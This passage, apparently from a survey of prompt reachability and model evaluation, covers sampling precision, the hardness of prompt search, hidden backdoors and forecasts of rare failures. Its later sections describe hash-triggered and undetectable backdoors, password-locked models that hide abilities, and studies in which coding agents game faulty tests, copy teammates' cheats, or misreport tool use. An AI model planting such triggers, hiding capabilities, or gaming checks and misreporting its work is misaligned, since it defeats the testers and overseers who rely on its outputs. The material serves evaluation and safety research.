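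The random numbers used for sampling can impose a tighter limit. According to *DiFR* (2025), most modern systems for running language models draw a token by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total. The noise is $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest $u$ below 1 is $1-2^{-24}$, so the noise never exceeds about 16.6, as *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) points out. In 64-bit arithmetic the limit is about 36.7. The top token's noise falls below −3 only about twice in a billion draws. With 32-bit noise, a token whose score is more than about 20 below the top score is therefore almost never drawn.

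Rare tokens that can still be sampled may come up at the wrong rate. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, its default 32-bit sampler is biased for events with a probability below about $10^{-7}$. A slower setting lowers this limit to about $10^{-14}$. The paper on masked diffusion models, which produce text by filling in blanks over many steps, found that the cap on noise noticeably reduced the variety of their text. It found no notable problem for models that write one token after another. *GRAFT* (2026) tested a common 32-bit sampler on an artificial distribution, and over 400,000 draws the unlikely outcomes came up 99.3% as often as they should. But an event with a probability of $10^{-7}$ has only a 4% chance of occurring at all in that many draws, so the test can't detect a bias that affects only events this rare.

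The worked example of the mixture theorem also starts with a gap of 20, since the ill-behaved component has log odds of −20. If the well-behaved component is almost certain of its next token, the noise cap alone would keep the other component's tokens from ever appearing without a prompt. One sentence of the attack narrows the gap to 15, where those tokens can appear. Like truncation, the cap hides rare behavior from a tester but does little to stop a prompt that makes the behavior common.

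Rounding also affects tokens that are not rare. In bf16, neighboring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20, and greedy decoding must break a tie. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) compared two programs that ran the same model with the same random numbers, at positions where more than one token was possible. The programs chose different tokens 1.6% of the time with bf16 output layers, 0.9% with fp32 ones and 3.9% when the weights were in an 8-bit format. If differences were independent, a 1.6% rate would mean that the two programs disagree at least once in 100 such positions about 80% of the time. A prompt that forces an output on one system may therefore fail on another that runs the same weights.

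### Long contexts that rounding merges

The proof that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states assumes exact arithmetic, and a counting argument shows that it fails with rounding. A final vector of 4,096 numbers in a 16-bit format has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more prompts of about 3,950 tokens than possible final vectors, so some of these prompts must share one. Prompts that share a final vector give the same next-token probabilities, although the model may still distinguish them later, because it can attend to earlier positions again.

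Repetitive text can merge much sooner. Suppose a layer averages over a start token with the value 0 and $n$ ones with the value 1. The average is $n/(n+1)$, or 0.9524 for 20 ones and 0.9545 for 21. In bf16, both round to 0.953125. From 511 ones on, the average rounds to exactly 1, so adding more ones doesn't change it. A layer that stored the start token's share, $1/(n+1)$, could still distinguish 1,000 ones from 2,000, but not from 1,001.

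In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that limited precision can make a transformer with several layers unable to distinguish two different texts. They compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. If the influence of position fades with distance, the final vectors of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts grow, so at some length a computer with limited precision can't separate them. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors for two sequences of ones was near the limit of the number format's precision at a length of about 50. Varying the digits delayed this convergence, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

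In a related test, Gemini 1.5 had to name the last digit of a long sequence of ones that ended in a zero. It started to answer "one" when the sequence was about 300 digits long. It did considerably better when the prompt hinted that the digit was not necessarily a one and told it to check carefully. In this test at least, the number format can't have made the right answer impossible, since changing the prompt recovered it in many cases.

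*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact version for a narrower class of transformers. The proof depends on how rounding affects a running sum. With the eight significant bits of bf16, a sum that grows by 1 at a time stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. The sums inside attention likewise stop changing when a token repeats often enough. Past a threshold, another copy leaves all the scores for the next token exactly the same. For a transformer with 32 layers, 16-bit arithmetic and no position information, the threshold is at most about 2.1 million tokens.

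As a result, no prompt can make greedy decoding produce certain outputs. Suppose the target is the letter b repeated a set number of times, more than the threshold, followed by a stop token. Past the threshold, the model has to choose b again and later choose the stop token, but its scores are the same at both points, so it either stops too early or repeats b until the context window is full. Plain sampling can still produce the target by chance. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar insensitivity to repeated tokens to bound the number of outputs a transformer can produce.

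The theorem doesn't cover rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, and it assumes that the computer adds terms one by one from left to right. But models outside its scope fail in similar ways. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. Guo and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer that records each token's distance from the start of the text in the vectors attention passes on. It copied every kind of string perfectly up to 2,000 characters, the longest in its training, and almost perfectly up to about 5,000. The failure therefore comes from how a model handles position, and low-precision transformers can avoid it.

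Rounding also breaks the transformer that Qiu and colleagues built to run any program, which has to tell nearly identical position vectors apart. In bf16, the rounded vector for cell 7 has a dot product of 0.9968 with itself but 0.9999 with the vector for cell 6, so the transformer would read the wrong cell. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* found the same error, at the same two cells, in an earlier construction. In fp32, the difference between neighboring cells shrinks to the size of a rounding error at around cell 50. The paper's own transformer avoids the problem by writing positions in binary.

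## If a suitable prompt exists, can it be found?

A suitable prompt can exist even if no one can find it. Yu and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can quickly decide, for every transformer and task, whether a suitable text prompt exists.

P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

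Yu and colleagues study a version of the problem whose input is a transformer, a list of questions with their right answers, a limit on the average loss, and a limit on the prompt's length that is polynomial in the length of the answers. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, because it only requires running the transformer and adding up the loss. But deciding whether any prompt meets both limits is NP-complete, even if the list contains a single question. The problem is still NP-complete if the prompt must instead make the transformer give the right answers under greedy decoding.

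### Turning a formula into a prompt search

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. It asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". For example:

1. p or q or r
2. not p, or q, or r
3. not p, or q, or not r

For each formula, Yu and colleagues build a transformer whose vocabulary has one token per variable and one per clause. The question is the token for clause 1, and the right answer is the remaining clause tokens in order, followed by the stop token. The prompt represents a choice of true or false for each variable. A variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the text, and as false if the token is absent. Attention can measure these shares because it computes averages.

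After each clause token, the transformer gives the next one a high probability only if the prompt makes the current clause true. In a simplified version, the example works like this:

| Variables named in the prompt | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | true | Writes 2, then goes wrong |
| p and r | true | true | false | Writes 2 and 3, then fails to stop |
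| q and r | true | true | true | Gives the whole answer |

If an assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true, then a prompt that repeats the token of every true variable equally often works. Conversely, one can read an assignment that makes the formula true off any working prompt. The encoding can't handle the assignments "all true" and "all false", but one can check those two directly. A fast method for finding prompts would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

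One step of the published proof needs repair. To keep the clause tokens in order, the transformer lowers a token's score when other clause tokens appear in the text. The answer's own earlier tokens add to this penalty, so with $M$ clauses and $3M$ copies of each variable's token, it can outweigh the reward for a true clause. Using on the order of $M^3$ copies instead makes the penalty negligible and keeps the prompt's length polynomial.

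When the formula in this construction has 20 clauses, a working prompt gives the right answer a probability above 99.999%. If the formula can't be true, every prompt leaves that probability below 50%. So it is also NP-hard to tell whether the best prompt is nearly certain to work or more likely to fail than not.

Writing the answer into the prompt doesn't help, because this transformer, unlike most chat models, can't copy.

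### What a worst case leaves open

The transformer is part of the problem's input, and Yu and colleagues design a new one for each formula, with a vocabulary that grows with the formula. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how hard it is to find prompts for a particular released model. A single model with a fixed context window has finitely many possible prompts, and NP-completeness describes only how difficulty grows with the size of the input.

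The search can still be hard when the model is fixed. The transformer that Qiu and colleagues built runs any program in its prompt. An operator could give it a program that reads the user's text as true/false values for the variables in a formula and prints "yes" only if those values make the formula true. Deciding whether any user text of limited length leads to "yes" is then as hard as 3-SAT. Without the length limit, the corresponding question for arbitrary programs is undecidable.

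An NP-complete search can also be easy in practice. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if P and NP differ, 3-SAT solvers and neural networks may work well on the problems people care about. Prompts for a trained model may be easier to find than prompts for a transformer wired to check a formula, because the two have little in common.

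Yu and colleagues add that their hardness results for optimal prompts don't extend to the gradient-based searches that people use, because most stop at a local optimum. Such a search can find good prompts quickly. But if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time search can find a suitable prompt in every case where one exists.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, the same reduction could support a stronger conclusion under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH states that for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. If ETH were true, finding prompts for the transformers built from those formulas would also take exponential time.

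OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis that month. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm found by an internal Claude model, where $o(n)$ stands for a quantity that grows more slowly than $n$. For a formula with $m$ clauses, OpenAI's algorithm takes

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

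The improvement over trying all $2^n$ choices appears only at enormous sizes. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still $0.97n$ for a million variables and falls to $0.31n$ at $2^{1024}$ variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every choice below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical solvers use.

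The theorem by Yu and colleagues still applies because it doesn't depend on ETH and P versus NP is still open. The refutation of ETH removes the exponential lower bound, because someone could now read the formula off the constructed transformer's weights and solve it in less than exponential time. Finding prompts for other transformers may still take exponential time. As Fortnow notes, the failure of ETH doesn't make the statements people derived from it false.

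The new algorithm doesn't provide a faster way to search for prompts, either. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about $2^{166}$ ten-token prompts, too many to try them all. To use the algorithm, one would have to express the whole model as a 3-SAT formula, with variables for the intermediate results of its arithmetic. A model with seven billion weights does billions of multiplications per token, so the formula would have billions of variables. With seven billion variables, even a running time of $2^{0.01n}$ would mean $2^{70{,}000{,}000}$ steps. According to Fortnow, the algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for the traveling salesman problem because translating that problem into 3-SAT also adds too many variables.

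### Triggers that nobody can search for

People can also build models in which a suitable prompt certainly exists, but finding it would require breaking a cryptographic scheme. The hidden mechanism that the prompt sets off is called a backdoor, and the prompt is its trigger.

A simple design uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter changes the fingerprint completely. Suppose someone adds a circuit to a language model's weights that computes the prompt's fingerprint and switches to harmful behavior only if it matches a stored one. Anyone who reads the weights can find the stored fingerprint, but they still need a text that produces it. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a random guess has about a 1 in $10^{77}$ chance of succeeding. Gradients don't help, because a nearly correct prompt has the same effect as any other wrong one. This design assumes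 that the hash function is one-way, meaning easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

A backdoor is "unelicitable" if nobody can set it off without the trigger. Draguns and colleagues built some in 2024 by writing the trigger check directly into a model's weights (Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). An inspector might notice the suspicious circuit and still be unable to find the trigger.

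Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an inspector could even notice a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The model is as accurate as it should be on all ordinary applications.

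They give three constructions, each with its own assumption:

| Construction | What is infeasible without the key | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A signature check added to any classifier | Finding one input on which the original and altered models differ, by querying both | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| Tampered random numbers in training with random Fourier features | Telling from the weights and training data whether there is a backdoor | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard: nobody can efficiently detect a hidden direction along which random data are nearly periodic |
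| Tampered random numbers in a network with one hidden ReLU layer | Telling from the weights and training data whether there is a backdoor | Sparse PCA is hard: nobody can efficiently detect a hidden direction with few nonzero coordinates in random data |

In the signature construction, the model changes its decision if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Even someone who has seen many triggers can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this backdoor may remain after further training with gradient descent.

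The other two guarantees concern detection. They mean that an efficient search for inputs that change the model's decision can't succeed noticeably more often on a model with the backdoor than on one without it. The search can still succeed, because ordinary classifiers also have inputs for which a tiny change flips the result.

These constructions are all for classifiers, not language models. Their assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would disprove them all. The refutation of ETH doesn't disprove them, because they rule out only polynomial-time attacks and the new 3-SAT algorithm takes more than polynomial time.

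### Locks that training can install

Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only add examples to a model's training data can't create a cryptographic lock, because training on examples can't teach a model a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Suppose an attacker labels inputs by whether they contain a trigger, and a model trained on them learns a rule for recognizing triggers in new inputs. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too.

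Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success rose together with the defender's success at reconstructing the rule. Another version relied on Learning With Rounding, the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from rounded results. Neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance in that version.

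In another test with rules of varying complexity, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker when the labels were exact. When the labels came from an existing method for guessing triggers, the defender needed more examples, and the number of extra examples grew with the rule's complexity.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, but someone searching from scratch has none. A password of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of $10^{50}$ possibilities. It is easy to train a model to respond to such a password, and a single recorded use would reveal it. Without that record, Kaneko's argument provides no way to find the password.

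*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies models of this kind. In the training data, each problem has a strong answer if the prompt contains the password and a weaker model's answer if it doesn't. A wrong password appears in 80% of the prompts with weak answers, which teaches the model to ignore other odd phrases. The default password is an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Using a different password made little difference.

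Fine-tuning recovered abilities that prompting without the password had missed. It does not need to find the password, because the ability is still in the weights and training only has to make the model use it in every context. A tester with access to the weights can therefore use fine-tuning to check for abilities that a prompt search has missed. No cryptographic assumption protects a password lock of this kind, but a hash-based backdoor could still resist fine-tuning if the weights stored the hidden behavior in encrypted form.

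Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so its success doesn't prove that a text prompt could have produced the same behavior. In a password-locked model, we know such a prompt exists because the researchers trained the model to respond to it.

### The best prompt may not look like the task

Most models in use have no deliberate lock, but their best prompts can still be hard to guess. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats prompting as a search for the text that makes a good predictor behave as desired. It shows that the best prompts can look strange to anyone who doesn't know the model's pretraining data, and that typical examples of the task can be surprisingly poor prompts.

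For example, suppose half of the coins in pretraining were fair and half landed heads 70% of the time, and we want the model to predict flips of the 70% coin. A typical run of ten flips from that coin has seven heads and three tails. But each head multiplies the odds that the flips come from the 70% coin by 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6, so the best ten-flip prompt is ten heads, a run that coin would produce less than 3% of the time.

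Now suppose 1% of the coins in pretraining always landed heads, with the rest again split evenly. Ten heads then point partly to one of those. The table gives the probability that an ideal predictor assigns to the 70% coin after each prompt:

| Prompt | Two kinds of coin | With 1% always-heads coins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 69% | 69% |
| 9 heads, 1 tail | 93% | 93% |
| 10 heads | 97% | 57% |

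A few unusual sources in the training data can thus turn the best prompt into a mediocre one, and people who write prompts rarely know the training data in such detail. The same logic may explain why automated searches sometimes settle on odd-looking text. A prompt works by being much more probable under the desired behavior than under its rivals, even if it is improbable under all of them.

Wenliang and colleagues report that even trying every prompt did not reliably identify the best ones for trained networks. One likely reason is that many prompts perform almost equally well, so small errors in the network or the measurement can change their ranking. The researchers saw similar patterns when they applied the same approach to frontier models.

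### How much searching it takes

Searches also have to judge prompts on a sample of questions, and a prompt that does well on the sample may fail elsewhere. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on this gap for all prompts of up to $L$ tokens at once. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $N$ randomly drawn examples, the success rate on the sample differs from the rate on all questions by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln V}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}$$

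with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten-token prompts, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, keeping the gap below ten percentage points takes about 100,000 examples. A standard argument that treats the prompts as a finite list lowers this to about 6,000.

With too few examples, a search can find a prompt that fits them by accident. For a sample of 100 questions, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer for which there is very probably a 38-token prompt that succeeds on the whole sample but on at most a tenth of all questions. An ordinary model need not behave this way, but the example shows why testers should try a prompt on questions that were not used in the search.

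How hard a prompt is to find depends on the target and the search method. The gradient-guided search by Bhargava and colleagues worked much better when the target was a natural next token than when it was a token drawn at random, and it started over for each target.

Evaluators can instead train an investigator agent, a language model that proposes prompts for whatever behavior they specify. Most of the compute then goes into training the agent. Suppose that training takes as much compute as 10,000 separate searches, and that each target afterwards takes a hundredth of a search. The agent then uses less compute overall once there are more than about 10,100 targets. It can also apply what worked on one behavior to similar ones. But it will tend to propose the kinds of prompts that were rewarded in training, so it may repeatedly miss a trigger unlike any of them.

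### What a failed search shows

Suppose evaluators run a search 300 times, each time from a new random starting point, and never find a suitable prompt. As with randomly drawn prompts, they can conclude with 95% confidence that a single run has less than a 1% chance of success. If so, finding a prompt with this method would take more than 100 runs on average, or over three hours of computing at two minutes per run.

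This only bounds the effort needed with the method tested. The same 300 failures would occur if no suitable prompt existed, if one existed that this search almost never finds, or if the model had a hash-based backdoor that its builder could trigger on the first try. A better search method can also make an old estimate of the effort obsolete without any change to the model.

Showing that no prompt works takes a different kind of argument, such as the geometric proof that greedy decoding can never choose certain tokens. Proofs like this are known for only a few behaviors.

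Evaluators can at least measure how well a search method works by testing it on models with known triggers. If the method finds none of 20 passwords that colleagues have planted, its failure to find a trigger in another model is poor evidence that none exists. If it finds all 20, that failure is better evidence, but only about triggers that resemble the planted ones.

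## What do the results say about a model in use?

A prompt that triggers a behavior can exist, and be easy to find, without ever coming up while people use the model. To predict whether the behavior will occur, we also need to know who or what writes the model's input, how often that input triggers the behavior, and what the rest of the product does to the model's input and output.

Let $D(c)$ be the share of uses in which the model reads the context $c$, and $p(c)$ the probability that it then shows the behavior. The expected number of incidents in $n$ uses is

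$$n\sum_c D(c)\,p(c).$$

The reachability theorems are about whether $p(c)$ can be large for some $c$. They require no assumption about $D(c)$, which could be zero for every context where $p(c)$ is large.

Suppose the sum is one in ten million. A billion uses then produce about 100 incidents. If the uses are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. A test of a million uses has a 90% chance of showing none.

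Uses are often not independent. Suppose one context in ten million always triggers the behavior, and the billion uses come in 1,000 batches of a million that share a context, such as copies of one automated job. The expected number of incidents is still 100, but there is now a 99.99% chance of no incidents and a 0.01% chance of at least a million.

### Nobody has to attack the model

The triggering text can come from ordinary work. AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, increasingly read each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how this affects cheating.

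Each agent got a programming problem in which the expected answer in one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

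Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, into teams with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The weights were the same throughout, and live teammates wrote every entry. No teammate was trying to make a model misbehave, although Vaid supplied the faulty tests and, in most of the other experiments, planted the first cheat.

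The cheat in the record accounts for only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents (44%) to cheat. When Vaid planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats, the cheating rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. For GPT-4.1 it rose from 9% to 86%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

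Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. 172 agents then had one of these cheats in their record, and 59 of them cheated too.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. With warnings, it was 12% in that same round. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

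In such a network, a model's outputs become contexts that trigger the same behavior again. $D(c)$ then depends on how often the model has already misbehaved, so a developer can't rely on a single measurement before release.

These experiments show that a small change in ordinary text can drastically change a model's behavior, but they don't confirm any one theorem. In the mixture theorem's terms, an accepted cheat could be evidence that the text comes from a source where cheating is normal. Vaid discusses two other explanations. The label may have worked as permission, which would explain why it matters so much, and the record gave agents a working method to copy, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

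The size of the effect is also consistent with several explanations. For GPT-4.1, the first accepted cheat raised the log odds of cheating by about 4.1, while the next two together added only 0.9. Later cheats may provide less evidence than the first, or the model may have already switched to an ill-behaved component that cheats about 95% of the time. A model that copies any method it understands could produce the same numbers.

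None of the theorems predicts which models will be susceptible. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on small open models can pass cheating on to stronger closed ones. As Vaid notes, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study, so a developer's models may do well in one setting and badly in another.

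### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer can't test a billion queries, but can measure how likely each tested query is to produce a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's "elicitation probability", and in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* they use the probabilities from tested queries to forecast failures in a larger deployment. Two queries that the model refuses in a single test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

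Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches. The highest value among $n$ sampled queries is typically near $Q(n)$, so it tends to grow with the number of queries. To forecast this growth, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against $\log n$. This means that

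$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-r},$$

where a fit to the ten highest scores in the test determines the positive constants $C$ and $r$.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 10,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The logarithm of the probability halved as $n$ grew by a factor of 100. If the line continues, one query in a million has an elicitation probability of at least 1%, and one in 100 million has at least 10%. A test of 10,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly find no failures.

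To check such forecasts, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, trying to get instructions for making it. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, it was that close in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer.

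Another experiment used no attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test had made that answer the likelier one. The paper acknowledges that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

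The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on real user messages marked as toxic, where the behavior was a reply starting with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models.

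Such forecasts fail badly if the test lacks a rare kind of input. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's setups, 0.32% of the prompts belong to an especially effective kind. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the other prompts. A password-locked model is an extreme case, because near misses without the password may not show how the model behaves with it.

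Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also found that rewording a request without adversarial intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They showed, too, that checking only one reply per request can miss harmful answers. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

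### What happens before and after the model

The prompt in an existence theorem is the text that the model reads, which may differ from what the user typed. Mguni and colleagues list some of the ways a system can change the user's text, such as rewriting it for safety, summarizing it to fit a length limit and cutting what doesn't fit the context window. If a product trims each message to 100 tokens, a user can't send a 300-token prompt in one message, but may be able to spread it over several. A system prompt raises the prompt length at which the mixture theorem guarantees success.

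If an output filter catches a random 99% of incidents, the 100 incidents in the earlier example fall to about one. But a filter may instead miss everything in a particular language, and it then provides no protection against an attacker who knows this and writes in that language.

The trigger can also come from a model's surroundings. In Vaid's experiments, a sentence in the instructions led 44% of single agents to cheat, and an operator could easily write such a sentence in good faith.

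Differences between a simulated product and the real one can make a forecast inaccurate even when the conversations are realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the last reply with one that a new model wrote in a simulated version of the product. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the simulation and again in real use after the release. The median error across several releases was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

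The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, 21 times as many. Most of this error arose because the simulated product differed from the real one, for example in how its tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

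### Which safety claims do the theorems contradict?

A developer might claim that the probability of a behavior stays below some limit $\epsilon$ in every context the model can read. A theorem that proves the probability exceeds $\epsilon$ in some context contradicts this claim if the model meets the theorem's premises. For released models, those premises are often unverified. For instance, nobody has shown that a current chatbot contains the persistent ill-behaved component that the mixture theorem needs. A prompt that pushes the probability above $\epsilon$ is therefore usually better evidence against the claim.

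A narrower claim covers only stated contexts, such as agents that work alone on a certain set of programming problems. Vaid's finding that 7% of such agents cheated holds even though 94% cheated when an accepted cheat was in view. Similarly, an existence theorem doesn't refute a claim about stated contexts unless it shows that at least one of those contexts triggers the behavior. If the claim is about an average rate, the triggering contexts must also come up often enough to push the rate over the claimed limit.

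The theorems don't show that such a claim is true, either, which takes evidence from the stated contexts. With random testing, a developer would need about 30 million uses without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million. OpenAI puts the limit of its simulation at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends targeted testing for anything rarer. A failed search for a triggering prompt measures only how hard it is to find one with that method.

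The claim also has to specify how the contexts arise. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies to artificially generated prompts. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, so each one describes a model together with a source of prompts. The same is true of the reachable sets that Cheng and colleagues sampled. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files, so their rates may not apply to those uses.

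A claim about stated contexts can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a prompt that always triggers some behavior appears in one conversation in a billion, and the developer correctly claims that the behavior's overall rate is below one in ten million. Then someone posts the prompt online, and it begins to appear in one conversation in a thousand. The claim was true of the earlier conversations, but the rate is now at least 10,000 times the stated limit.
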